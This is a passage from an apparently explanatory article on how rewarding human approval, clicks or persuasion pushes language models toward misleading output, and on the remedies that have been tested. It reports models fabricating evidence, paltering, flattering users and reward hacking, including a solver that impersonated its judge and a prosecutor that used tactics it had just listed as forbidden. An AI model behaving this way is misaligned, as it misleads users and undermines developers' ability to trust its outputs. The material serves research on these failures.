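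| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.83 | −11.2 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model argued for a theory just as readily when told to. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the ordinary model supplied made-up evidence.

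Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. With the safeguards removed, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Debunking also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, whereas promotion had little effect.

False beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the promoting chatbot then learned that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant with the theory about aircraft trails ended at 10%. People who read misleading advertisements or campaign messages rarely get a correction this quick and thorough.

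### Why participants' ratings matter for training

Before any correction, Costello and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, and the debunking chatbot's 3.84. They also found the promoting chatbot more collaborative and felt it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose more after talking to the promoting chatbot. The second experiment produced similar ratings.

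Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but developers routinely measure approval with questions such as "How good were the assistant's arguments?" A reward based on the answers in this experiment would have favoured the chatbot that was spreading falsehoods.

The difference in argument quality is 0.33 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random participant from the promotion group would rate the arguments higher than a random participant from the debunking group about 59% of the time. For collaborative manner, the figure is about 62%. Both are close to the 60% preference in the earlier worked example, where strong optimisation for that preference led to a large increase in misleading drafts.

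The comparison isn't exact, since each participant talked to only one chatbot and never chose between two replies. It also doesn't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of agreement. People had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them, while the promoting one told them they might be right. Costello and colleagues think this may be why the promoting chatbot seemed less adversarial. A rater with no attachment to the theory might well have preferred the debunking chatbot.

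But many people who rate an assistant already have views on what they asked about. A shop owner who half believes her phone case is silicone is in much the same position as these participants. Asking her whether the assistant was biased might not help either, because participants rated the two chatbots about equally impartial.

### Telling the model to stick to the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the ordinary model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. The promoting chatbot's effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.83, while the debunking chatbot's stayed about the same, at 11.2. The revised version of the paper reports the two effects as 4.55 and 10.98, which doesn't change the conclusion.

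With the instruction, the promoting chatbot failed to argue properly for the theory in about 15% of conversations. It often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought up accurate information, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. Since belief rose by 4.83 points on average across all conversations, it must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%. Refusals and reversals therefore account for roughly half of the improvement, and weaker promotion accounts for the rest.

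GPT-4o must have been able to tell, to some extent, which claims were false, because the instruction reduced them so sharply. Its earlier falsehoods therefore weren't simply mistakes. The same is true of the shopping assistants that still answered a direct question correctly after approval training had taught them to mislead customers.

This result also complicates the by-product explanation. The average number of substantive claims per conversation fell only from 12.6 to 12.0, which can't explain why promotion became so much weaker. When a model argues for something false, at least some of its persuasive power seems to come from false claims.

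The two studies' results may differ because the models had to defend different kinds of positions. Plenty of facts support each side of most political questions, so a model can drop its false claims and still argue well. Far fewer facts support the idea that aircraft trails control people's behaviour. Similarly, an honest advertisement can persuade shoppers that a phone case protects the camera from scratches, but not that a polycarbonate case is made of silicone.

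Belief in the theories still rose under the truth instruction. It rose by 8.2 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering. The chatbot picked suggestive facts, left out their context, or placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. The riot-shield line about polycarbonate works the same way.

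The revised paper also tests several newer models with their usual safeguards, again giving them permission to lie. These tests showed no consistent advantage for the truth either, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Developers can therefore prevent this behaviour, at least when the request is plainly objectionable, but a model has much less reason to refuse a request for a phone case advertisement.

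### Questions with right and wrong answers

With a quiz, researchers can measure whether persuasion makes people's answers more or less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues gave Americans ten questions with two possible answers each. One question was which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the invented "Shiamesh". Some participants answered alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won bonuses.

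Participants went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the truth and 45.7% when it argued for a falsehood. Most of that gap reflects what people already knew, since those who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1. The sizes of the two effects didn't differ significantly.

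However, accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. On net, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that people would have gotten wrong on their own and turned about 22% of the right ones wrong. By that measure, truthful persuasion had an advantage, but not enough to protect many people from a persuasive liar. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers, with a larger lead when the aim was to deceive.

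Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point with each question, which might mean that people were growing more wary of it. Stafford's hope that unreliable models will lose people's trust depends on this sort of learning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI advisor. On the first four, the advisor either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

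| Did students learn the right answer after each question? | Persuaded on the fifth question by an advisor that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the right answers learned to distrust the bad advisor. Students who didn't see them were persuaded by the bad advisor 48% of the time and by the good one 38% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

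Jones and colleagues found that people can sometimes spot falsehoods unaided. On the first question, when students were confident of their own answers and the advisor had no track record, it persuaded them 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones. On questions students were unsure about, true answers were not detectably more persuasive than false ones. Students who noticed that an advisor was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. Of the persuasive strategies the researchers examined, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

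People who compare advertisements for a living or for a survey are usually like the students who never saw the answers, because nobody tells them a week later that the case they chose was hard plastic.

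## What deployed systems show

Several companies have published what happened when they used real users' reactions to train their systems or select their outputs. The samples are large, but the companies decide what to measure, and they rarely measure whether users ended up with accurate beliefs.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

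OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including an additional approval reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the first account, OpenAI already used such ratings regularly in training.

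Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts. That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because relying on qualitative judgments such as the testers' feels risky, according to a commentary in the AI newsletter Interconnects.

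The user test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in a test based on ratings.

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy only partly to user feedback. It initially assessed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account compares the model with a copy trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. Neither account estimates how many people the model misled.

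OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over problems such as deception even when user tests look good. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily in its feedback. That change should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but not with falsehoods they never discover.

### Turning up the reward for approval

Meta ran the kind of comparison that is missing from OpenAI's accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only the weight on the "Love" reward differed between versions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

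| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users rarely give hearts, so the 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the models learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. The link between goodbyes and hearts is an example, from a commercial product, of the covariance that Shapira and colleagues describe.

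Helpfulness may have fallen because users' heart reactions conflict with it, or because the extra reward left less of the training effort for it. Han and colleagues favour the second explanation, and found that the two rewards were generally positively correlated. OpenAI made a similar remark about a weakened primary reward. If the second explanation is right, adding almost any new reward could erode honesty that depends on an existing one, even if the new reward doesn't favour falsehood.

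The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and the live test counted hearts, so neither measures whether the answers became less accurate. The biggest increases in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a false product claim would rarely come up.

Meta has also optimised the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased both how regularly people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how much they used them (by up to 19.4%). The exception was over-optimised. A reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, yet users who talked to it engaged 2.9% less. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

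Nie and colleagues monitored the replies for length, emoji, preachiness, needless refusals and violated instructions, among other things, but none of the production metrics they list measures whether replies mislead users. They also ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta's advertising tool is closer to the phone-case example. An advertiser enters text, and a language model suggests variations. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to imitate curated advertisements. They trained it further on clicks and called the result AdLlama.

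The click data came from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts with the same image and audience. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click rate counted as preferred. A reward model trained on about 7 million pairs could pick the preferred text in a new pair about 57% of the time, which isn't much better than chance but was enough to train on. Past a certain point in training, the reward kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers stopped before that point, using a second reward model and a small set of human judgments as a guide.

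Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model for ten weeks in early 2024. Click rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%), at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The figure covers all advertisements of the relevant type that the advertisers created, including any they wrote themselves, so the effect on the AI-written ones may have been larger.

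Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations with AdLlama, which suggests they liked what it wrote. The model therefore did well on both the choice reward Meta trained it on and a rough measure of approval that Meta did not use in training.

The comparison isolates the effect of the click training fairly well, because both models had the same starting point and the same imitation stage. But Jiang and colleagues report no check of whether the texts made accurate claims. They say future training should balance clicks against creativity and obedience to the advertiser's instructions, but they don't mention truth. The model worked from the advertiser's original text, so if that text didn't give a phone case's material, the model had no way to look it up. An advertiser had to select each variation before it ran, which would have caught some invented claims, at least when the advertiser knew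 the product and objected to the invention.

Meta has since moved from training language models on clicks to using clicks to search for better text. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged and guides its drafts with a ranking model trained on past tests. The researchers sent 40 AI-written and 10 human-written versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. The corresponding increases were 36.2% for a second email and 46.7% for a push notification.

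This is best-of-N selection with real recipients as the judges, and much of its effect comes from the number of drafts tested. The six most-opened emails were all AI-written, but with four AI drafts for every human one, that would happen about a quarter of the time even if the two groups were equally good. The ranking model contributed less than one might expect. The email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and none of its top ten beat the best human email.

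The prompts included instructions to maximise the engagement measure and to try different hooks and tones, but none to stay accurate. People reviewed the language model's drafts before they went out, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many were rejected or why. They also don't report purchases. Like clicks on Upworthy's headlines, opens can't show whether an email's content matched what its subject line promised.

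### Advertisements with a reward for accuracy

The Chinese search company Baidu has published more about how click and sales rewards affect accuracy. In *RELATE*, its researchers added rewards one at a time to a model that writes advertisements. The semantic-quality score in the table combines factual correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky content such as exaggerated or misleading claims.

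| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |

A conversion is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but sharply lowered quality. Rewarding quality as well restored it but lost most of the gain in conversions. Also penalising the specific words that broke a rule brought the conversion rate back up to 0.203% without lowering quality.

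This is some of the most direct published commercial evidence that a choice reward can make advertisements worse, including their accuracy. But the conversion rates are a model's predictions, and training may have exploited that model's errors. The combined score also doesn't show how much of the fall came from false claims and how much from irrelevant text. The finished system raised actual conversions by 9.19% over an older one, but Baidu didn't release the lower-quality version to the public for comparison.

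A later Baidu system suggests that accuracy can require a much smaller trade-off. In *INTERACTOR*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for predicted clicks, useful knowledge and consistency with the advertiser's web page. When a draft fails, a second model generates feedback on what is wrong, and the first writes a new draft. In one example, a draft for an electric piano advertised free shipping, which the page didn't mention. The second model flagged this, and the next draft advertised door-to-door delivery, which the page did offer.

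| System | Descriptions consistent with the web page | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with detailed rules and examples, no click training | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| Baidu's earlier system, same rewards but one attempt | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| New system, second-to-last turn | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| New system, final draft | 87.2% | 12.4% |

The last revision removed many unsupported claims and lowered predicted clicks by 0.1 percentage points. The written explanations seem to have been essential, since a version that learned only whether each draft had passed or failed reached 70.6%. Gemini, in the first row of the table, made more unsupported claims than any of the trained systems, which shows that a model can be inaccurate before anyone trains it on clicks.

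Another language model produced the consistency figures using the same instructions as the checker in training, so the new system had been trained on a test very similar to the one used to evaluate it. The model also checks advertisements against the advertiser's own web page, so if the page falsely describes a polycarbonate phone case as silicone, an advertisement that repeats the claim passes.

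In a live test with more than 60 million advertisement views, the new system raised revenue by 0.74%, and Baidu has used it for most of its traffic since late May 2026. Filters remove some of its faults. About 14% of the test descriptions for health advertisements were inconsistent with the web page, while the filters delete 4.3% of what the system writes each day. These percentages come from different samples, and the checker makes mistakes, but the gap suggests that some unsupported health claims get through.

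### Public votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question, and they vote for the better one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking. Companies advertise their positions in the ranking, so the votes influence both which models they release and how they train them.

In August 2024 the site's researchers estimated how much style affected the votes by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. The adjustment is imperfect, because a longer answer may win by being more informative, and it has no term for whether an answer is true. It also leaves the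 votes unchanged, so training on them will still reward length unless the developer makes a similar correction.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place on the ranking site, but the site had ranked an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and they changed their rules. The public version later ranked about 32nd.

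Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Testing many variants and publicising the best score is best-of-N applied to whole models, and it raises the winning score even if the variants' scores differ only by luck. The drop from second to 32nd shows how much a model's ranking can depend on which version voters see. It provides little evidence about honesty, because nobody has published a comparison of how often the two versions misled people.

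### Political emails without AI

Political campaigns chose messages by recipients' reactions long before language models could write them. Joshua Green reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2012 that Barack Obama's campaign tested as many as 18 versions of a fundraising email on small groups of supporters, then sent the winner to everybody else. One email with the subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 alternatives and raised more than $2.6 million. The staff were poor at predicting winners, much like Meta's ranking model.

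For a 2023 study, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organisations during the 2020 American election cycle. They measured how often senders used six tactics to get people to open an email. Three were directly deceptive, such as a sender line that made the email look like part of an existing conversation. The typical active sender used these in 5% of its emails. The other three relied on pressure or curiosity, such as sensational clickbait, and the typical sender used them in 37%.

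The researchers also collected emails at several locations in the United States and found that campaigns sent different people different versions. They concluded that senders refine these tactics through testing. This is good evidence that campaigns test emails with manipulative wording, but it doesn't establish that testing causes them to manipulate. A campaign may use a fake reply line because its consultant recommends it or its rivals use one, and test only the details. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which versions won, or to compare similar campaigns that did and didn't test.

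The emails show that this kind of persuasion doesn't require a language model. They also suggest why a model trained on previously successful emails could learn the same tactics, since a subject line that fakes a reply and raises the open rate looks like any other success in the data.

### Advertising inside chatbots

Advertising gives a chatbot company a new kind of feedback, because the company can record whether a user clicked on a product after a conversation. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the advertisements they see. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT. It said the advertisements would be labelled, would be separate from the answers, and would not influence them.

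If clicks on the advertisement below an answer are also used to reward the answer, a chatbot asked how to protect a phone could learn to exaggerate the danger of dropping it. Using clicks only to choose which advertisement appears does not create this incentive.

*LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a method for placing advertisements within a chatbot's responses and training the system on predicted clicks. When the researchers hid the response from the model that predicts clicks, revenue fell by 55%. The text around an advertisement therefore seems to strongly affect whether people click, which gives companies a financial reason to reward the chatbot for writing surrounding text that gets clicks.

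### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Developers in these cases had a commercial incentive to train on user reactions. Training on clicks brought AdLlama's advertisers more clicks, and giving hearts extra weight brought Meta's chatbot more hearts. Developers also had to add length penalties, early stopping and limits on win rates because the models had started to exploit the rewards.

It is much harder to say how much the incentive makes a deployed system mislead people. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. Meta's experiments with hearts and AdLlama changed little besides the reward, but they didn't check whether what the models wrote was true. Baidu measured something close to accuracy as it changed the rewards, but only in offline tests.

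People and filters also affect which of a model's texts reach the public. Advertisers choose among AdLlama's suggestions, reviewers read Meta's promotional emails, and Baidu deletes advertisements that break its rules. The published texts may therefore be more accurate than what the reward trained the model to write, or less accurate if advertisers prefer the boldest suggestions.

Meta could answer part of the question with material it already has. It could give the imitation model and AdLlama the same few thousand original advertisements, then pay people to check each claim the models add against the advertiser's product page. Repeating the check on only the suggestions that advertisers selected would show whether advertisers tended to reject false claims or favour them.

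## Tests of changes to the feedback

Baidu made its advertisements more accurate by adding accuracy to the reward. A developer can also change when people judge a text, what they see alongside it, what instructions the model gets during training, and who the judges are.

### Judging after the outcome

A shopper who rates an advertisement before her parcel arrives is rating a prediction that the advertisement has already influenced. Liang and colleagues designed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) to avoid this problem. In their simulated shop, a language model generates the result of the customer's decision, such as whether the vacuum cleaner has the filter she needed, and she rates the service only after learning that result. This makes a false promise much less likely to earn a good rating, even though it may still lead to a sale.

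The table compares Llama 2 assistants trained with the two kinds of feedback, on the same two scales from −1 to 1 as before.

| Training method | When customers gave feedback | Average satisfaction | Average score of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
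| Direct preference optimisation | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A 70-billion-parameter model simulated these outcomes. When the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated them instead, reinforcement learning still produced a positive score of 0.12. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

The human study described earlier had a second group of 100 people, who shopped with answers from an assistant trained on hindsight. Their average satisfaction right after deciding was 3.69 out of 5, about the same as in the first group, whose assistant was trained on immediate feedback. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the second group's average was 3.71, while the first group's had fallen by about a point. The regret rate was 23% in the second group and 64% in the first. Because the two assistants differed only in the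 timing of their feedback, this is good evidence that timing matters. But the study used just ten shopping scenarios with prewritten answers, so it is weaker evidence about other products than its 200 participants might suggest.

The number of steps the simulation needs to cover depends on the claim. Liang and colleagues prove that the maximum error in comparing two conversations shrinks geometrically as the simulation covers more steps. For instance, if each step matters 90% as much as the one before and rewards span one unit per step, the maximum error is 9 units with no look-ahead, 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with fifty. One step is enough to reveal that a phone case isn't silicone, but testing a claim that it survives falls takes many more. If buyers can never check a claim, the simulator must already contain the correct answer.

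The simulator also needs the facts, which the shop experiment supplied. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the assistant no incentive to mislead, because nothing it says can change them. The assistant can't change them, but a fixed error can still reward a false claim. If the owner's notes don't mention the material and the simulator assumes that phone cases are silicone, the simulation will treat the assistant's claim as true whenever it makes up a silicone case.

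Feedback given in hindsight also has to come from the buyer's side, because a shop owner who rates an advertisement after seeing the month's sales may rate the silicone draft even higher. The customer service study *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* offers modest support for this. A second model in the study lied in 21% of cases before training, 17% to 18% after training toward honesty, and 23% to 25% after training toward the company's interests.

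### Subtracting a penalty

Another approach corrects the score rather than the raters' judgments. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and the same algebra applies to misleading claims.

Suppose a detector marks every misleading draft, and the developer subtracts λ from the score of each marked draft. Ideal training weights a draft by e^(βr), so the penalty multiplies a misleading draft's weight by e^(−βλ). Let m₁ be the average weight of misleading drafts before the penalty, and m₀ the average weight of honest ones. The misleading share stays where it started if

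m₁ · e^(−βλ) = m₀

Solving for λ, and applying no penalty when honest drafts already carry more weight, gives

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the earlier phone-case example, 10% of drafts were misleading and each beat an honest draft 60% of the time. This makes m₁/m₀ equal to 1.5^β, so λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, at any pressure. At β = 5, the misleading share is still 10% with the penalty, compared with 46% without it.

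When scores vary within a group, the required penalty λ generally depends on the pressure β. If raters catch one misleading draft in ten, as in the second version of that example, the required λ is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5. A penalty tuned on a lightly trained model may therefore be too small for a heavily trained one.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that meet the condition, this correction yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Raters' preference for lively writing, for example, still affects which honest drafts become common. But the penalty guarantees only that training won't make misleading advertisements more common. A developer who wants fewer of them than the original model wrote needs a larger penalty. In this example, a penalty of 1 would lower their share to about 0.6% at β = 5.

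All of this assumes a perfect detector. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of misleading drafts and wrongly marks 5% of honest ones. At β = 5, a penalty of 0.41 leaves 21% of the output misleading. Even a very large penalty leaves 15%, because the drafts the detector misses keep their full advantage. With a penalty that large, only unmarked drafts would remain, so the detector would find nothing wrong with the output.

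Shapira and colleagues warn that training can exploit a detector's systematic errors. They haven't trained a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### Checking claims and checking impressions

A detector that checks claims one at a time will miss paltering, such as the riot-shield line, because no single sentence states the false impression. A detector could judge the overall impression instead, but it would need reliable examples to learn from. The people who labelled paltering for Liang and colleagues hardly agreed. Testing what readers believe, as in the experiments on painkiller advertisements, avoids that disagreement, though the developer still has to think of the right question to ask them.

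Rewards for accuracy also have to deal with silence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from an ideal reward for long factual answers that combines precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, with recall, the share of relevant facts that it includes. Each corrects a weakness in the other. Suppose the owner's notes contain three facts:

| Advertisement | Precision | Recall | Sum |
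|---|---|---|---|
| Three facts and seven inventions | 30% | 100% | 1.30 |
| One fact | 100% | 33% | 1.33 |
| Three facts | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

Rewarding precision alone would score the second advertisement as highly as the third, and rewarding recall alone would not penalize the seven invented claims. When both are rewarded, the complete and honest advertisement scores highest by a wide margin.

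Recall could even discourage some paltering, if the list of relevant facts included unwelcome ones such as "hard plastic". Somebody would have to decide which unwelcome facts an advertisement must mention, and advertisers are normally free to leave most of them out. The practical version of the method also builds its checklist from facts the original model can reliably supply. That works for questions about history or science, but no model can reliably supply the material of a particular shop's phone case, so a developer would have to build the checklist from the product itself.

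### Rewarding persuasion while penalising misconduct

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a penalty on persuasive text. It turns 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a persuasion game. A language model acts as the prosecutor and tries over three rounds to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor gets a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model can check whether it has made something up.

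The researchers first trained two prosecutors, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using only belief change as the reward, measured by the rise in the juror's estimate of the chance of conviction. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

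These results are much worse than those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found only a small loss of accuracy when they used a belief-change reward to pick replies. Their method could only choose among drafts the model had already written. Wei and colleagues trained the model repeatedly, so it could build on each fabrication that succeeded. The juror is also a language model, which may be easier to fool than a person. Across 8,800 trials, fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, so the model didn't have to be dishonest to earn the reward.

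Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- **Written guidance.** They gave the prosecutor definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. This reduced misconduct by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger before training, but the effect faded as training went on. The model's reasoning sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly just before it used them.
- **Clean examples.** Before the belief-change training, they trained the prosecutor to imitate 614 trials without misconduct. This helped more at first, but it also faded.
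- **Lessons in spotting fabrications.** The prosecutor became almost perfect at recognising made-up evidence when asked, yet used about as many forbidden tactics as before.
- **A penalty.** They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic in a trial. With written guidance as well, this cut the number of such tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger.

Combining guidance, clean examples from a stronger model and the penalty worked best, cutting forbidden tactics by 72% and 60%. The prosecutors still became 31% and 49% more persuasive, compared with roughly 76% and 132% under the belief-change reward alone. Much of that larger gain was apparently hard to replace with honest argument, at least in 200 steps of training.

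The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, which includes fabrication, possibly because it counts kinds of tactics rather than each use. A prosecutor who invents one piece of evidence receives a penalty of 0.3, and inventing five more doesn't increase it. A penalty for each unsupported claim might work better. Another weakness in the evaluation is that the same model played the juror, identified misconduct for the penalty and counted it in the final test, so the prosecutors may partly have learned which misconduct that model fails to detect.

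With any fixed penalty, a sufficiently persuasive lie still increases the total reward. If inventing a witness raises the juror's belief by 40 points, the prosecutor gains 0.4 in reward and loses 0.3 to the penalty, a net gain of 0.1. *Position* (2026) argues that honesty should therefore be a constraint rather than one term in the reward. Under this constraint, a model could help with a sales pitch but could never assert a claim it internally represents as false, however much approval or success that would bring.

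This principle seems right, but it still requires a detector and misses two important cases. One is paltering, which asserts nothing false. The other is fabrication that the model may not represent as false, as when it invents silicone for a case it knows nothing about. Training could widen this second gap. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutors became worse at recognising fabricated evidence as the belief-change training progressed, so a rule against asserting what the model represents as false could cover less and less of what it made up.

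### Adding an opponent

The prosecutor in that experiment had no opponent. Researchers have proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge, as a way to supervise models that know more than the judge does. Each debater is rewarded only for winning, but its opponent can attack any false claim it makes.

The benefit depends on how well the judge can assess the attack. Suppose a judge accepts an honest advertisement 50% of the time and one with invented silicone 60% of the time, but only 20% if a rival exposes the invention. Inventing silicone then lowers the chance of acceptance if the rival exposes it more than a quarter of the time. If the rival instead accuses every advertisement of lying, and the judge believes half of the accusations whether or not they are true, a believed accusation cuts acceptance to 20% for honest advertisements too. The judge then accepts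 the honest advertisement 35% of the time and the one with invented silicone 40% of the time, so the dishonest advertisement is again more likely to be accepted.

Early tests of debate gave encouraging but mixed results. Without training the debaters, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led judges to more accurate answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. Training them to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge made it more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

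After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the single persuader quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' methods also worked on a different judge, but the single persuader's gains carried over less well, which suggests that it had partly learned one judge's weaknesses.

Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were right 68% of the time with a single persuader, 75% when they read separate arguments for both answers, and 77% with a full debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the case for each answer, and rebuttal added little. To get the same benefit, a developer would have to pair an advertisement for the phone case with a text arguing that the shopper shouldn't buy it.

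In more recent work with heavier training, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemini model trained to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. With an opposing critic that was rewarded whenever the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and didn't collapse afterwards. With a reward based on the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

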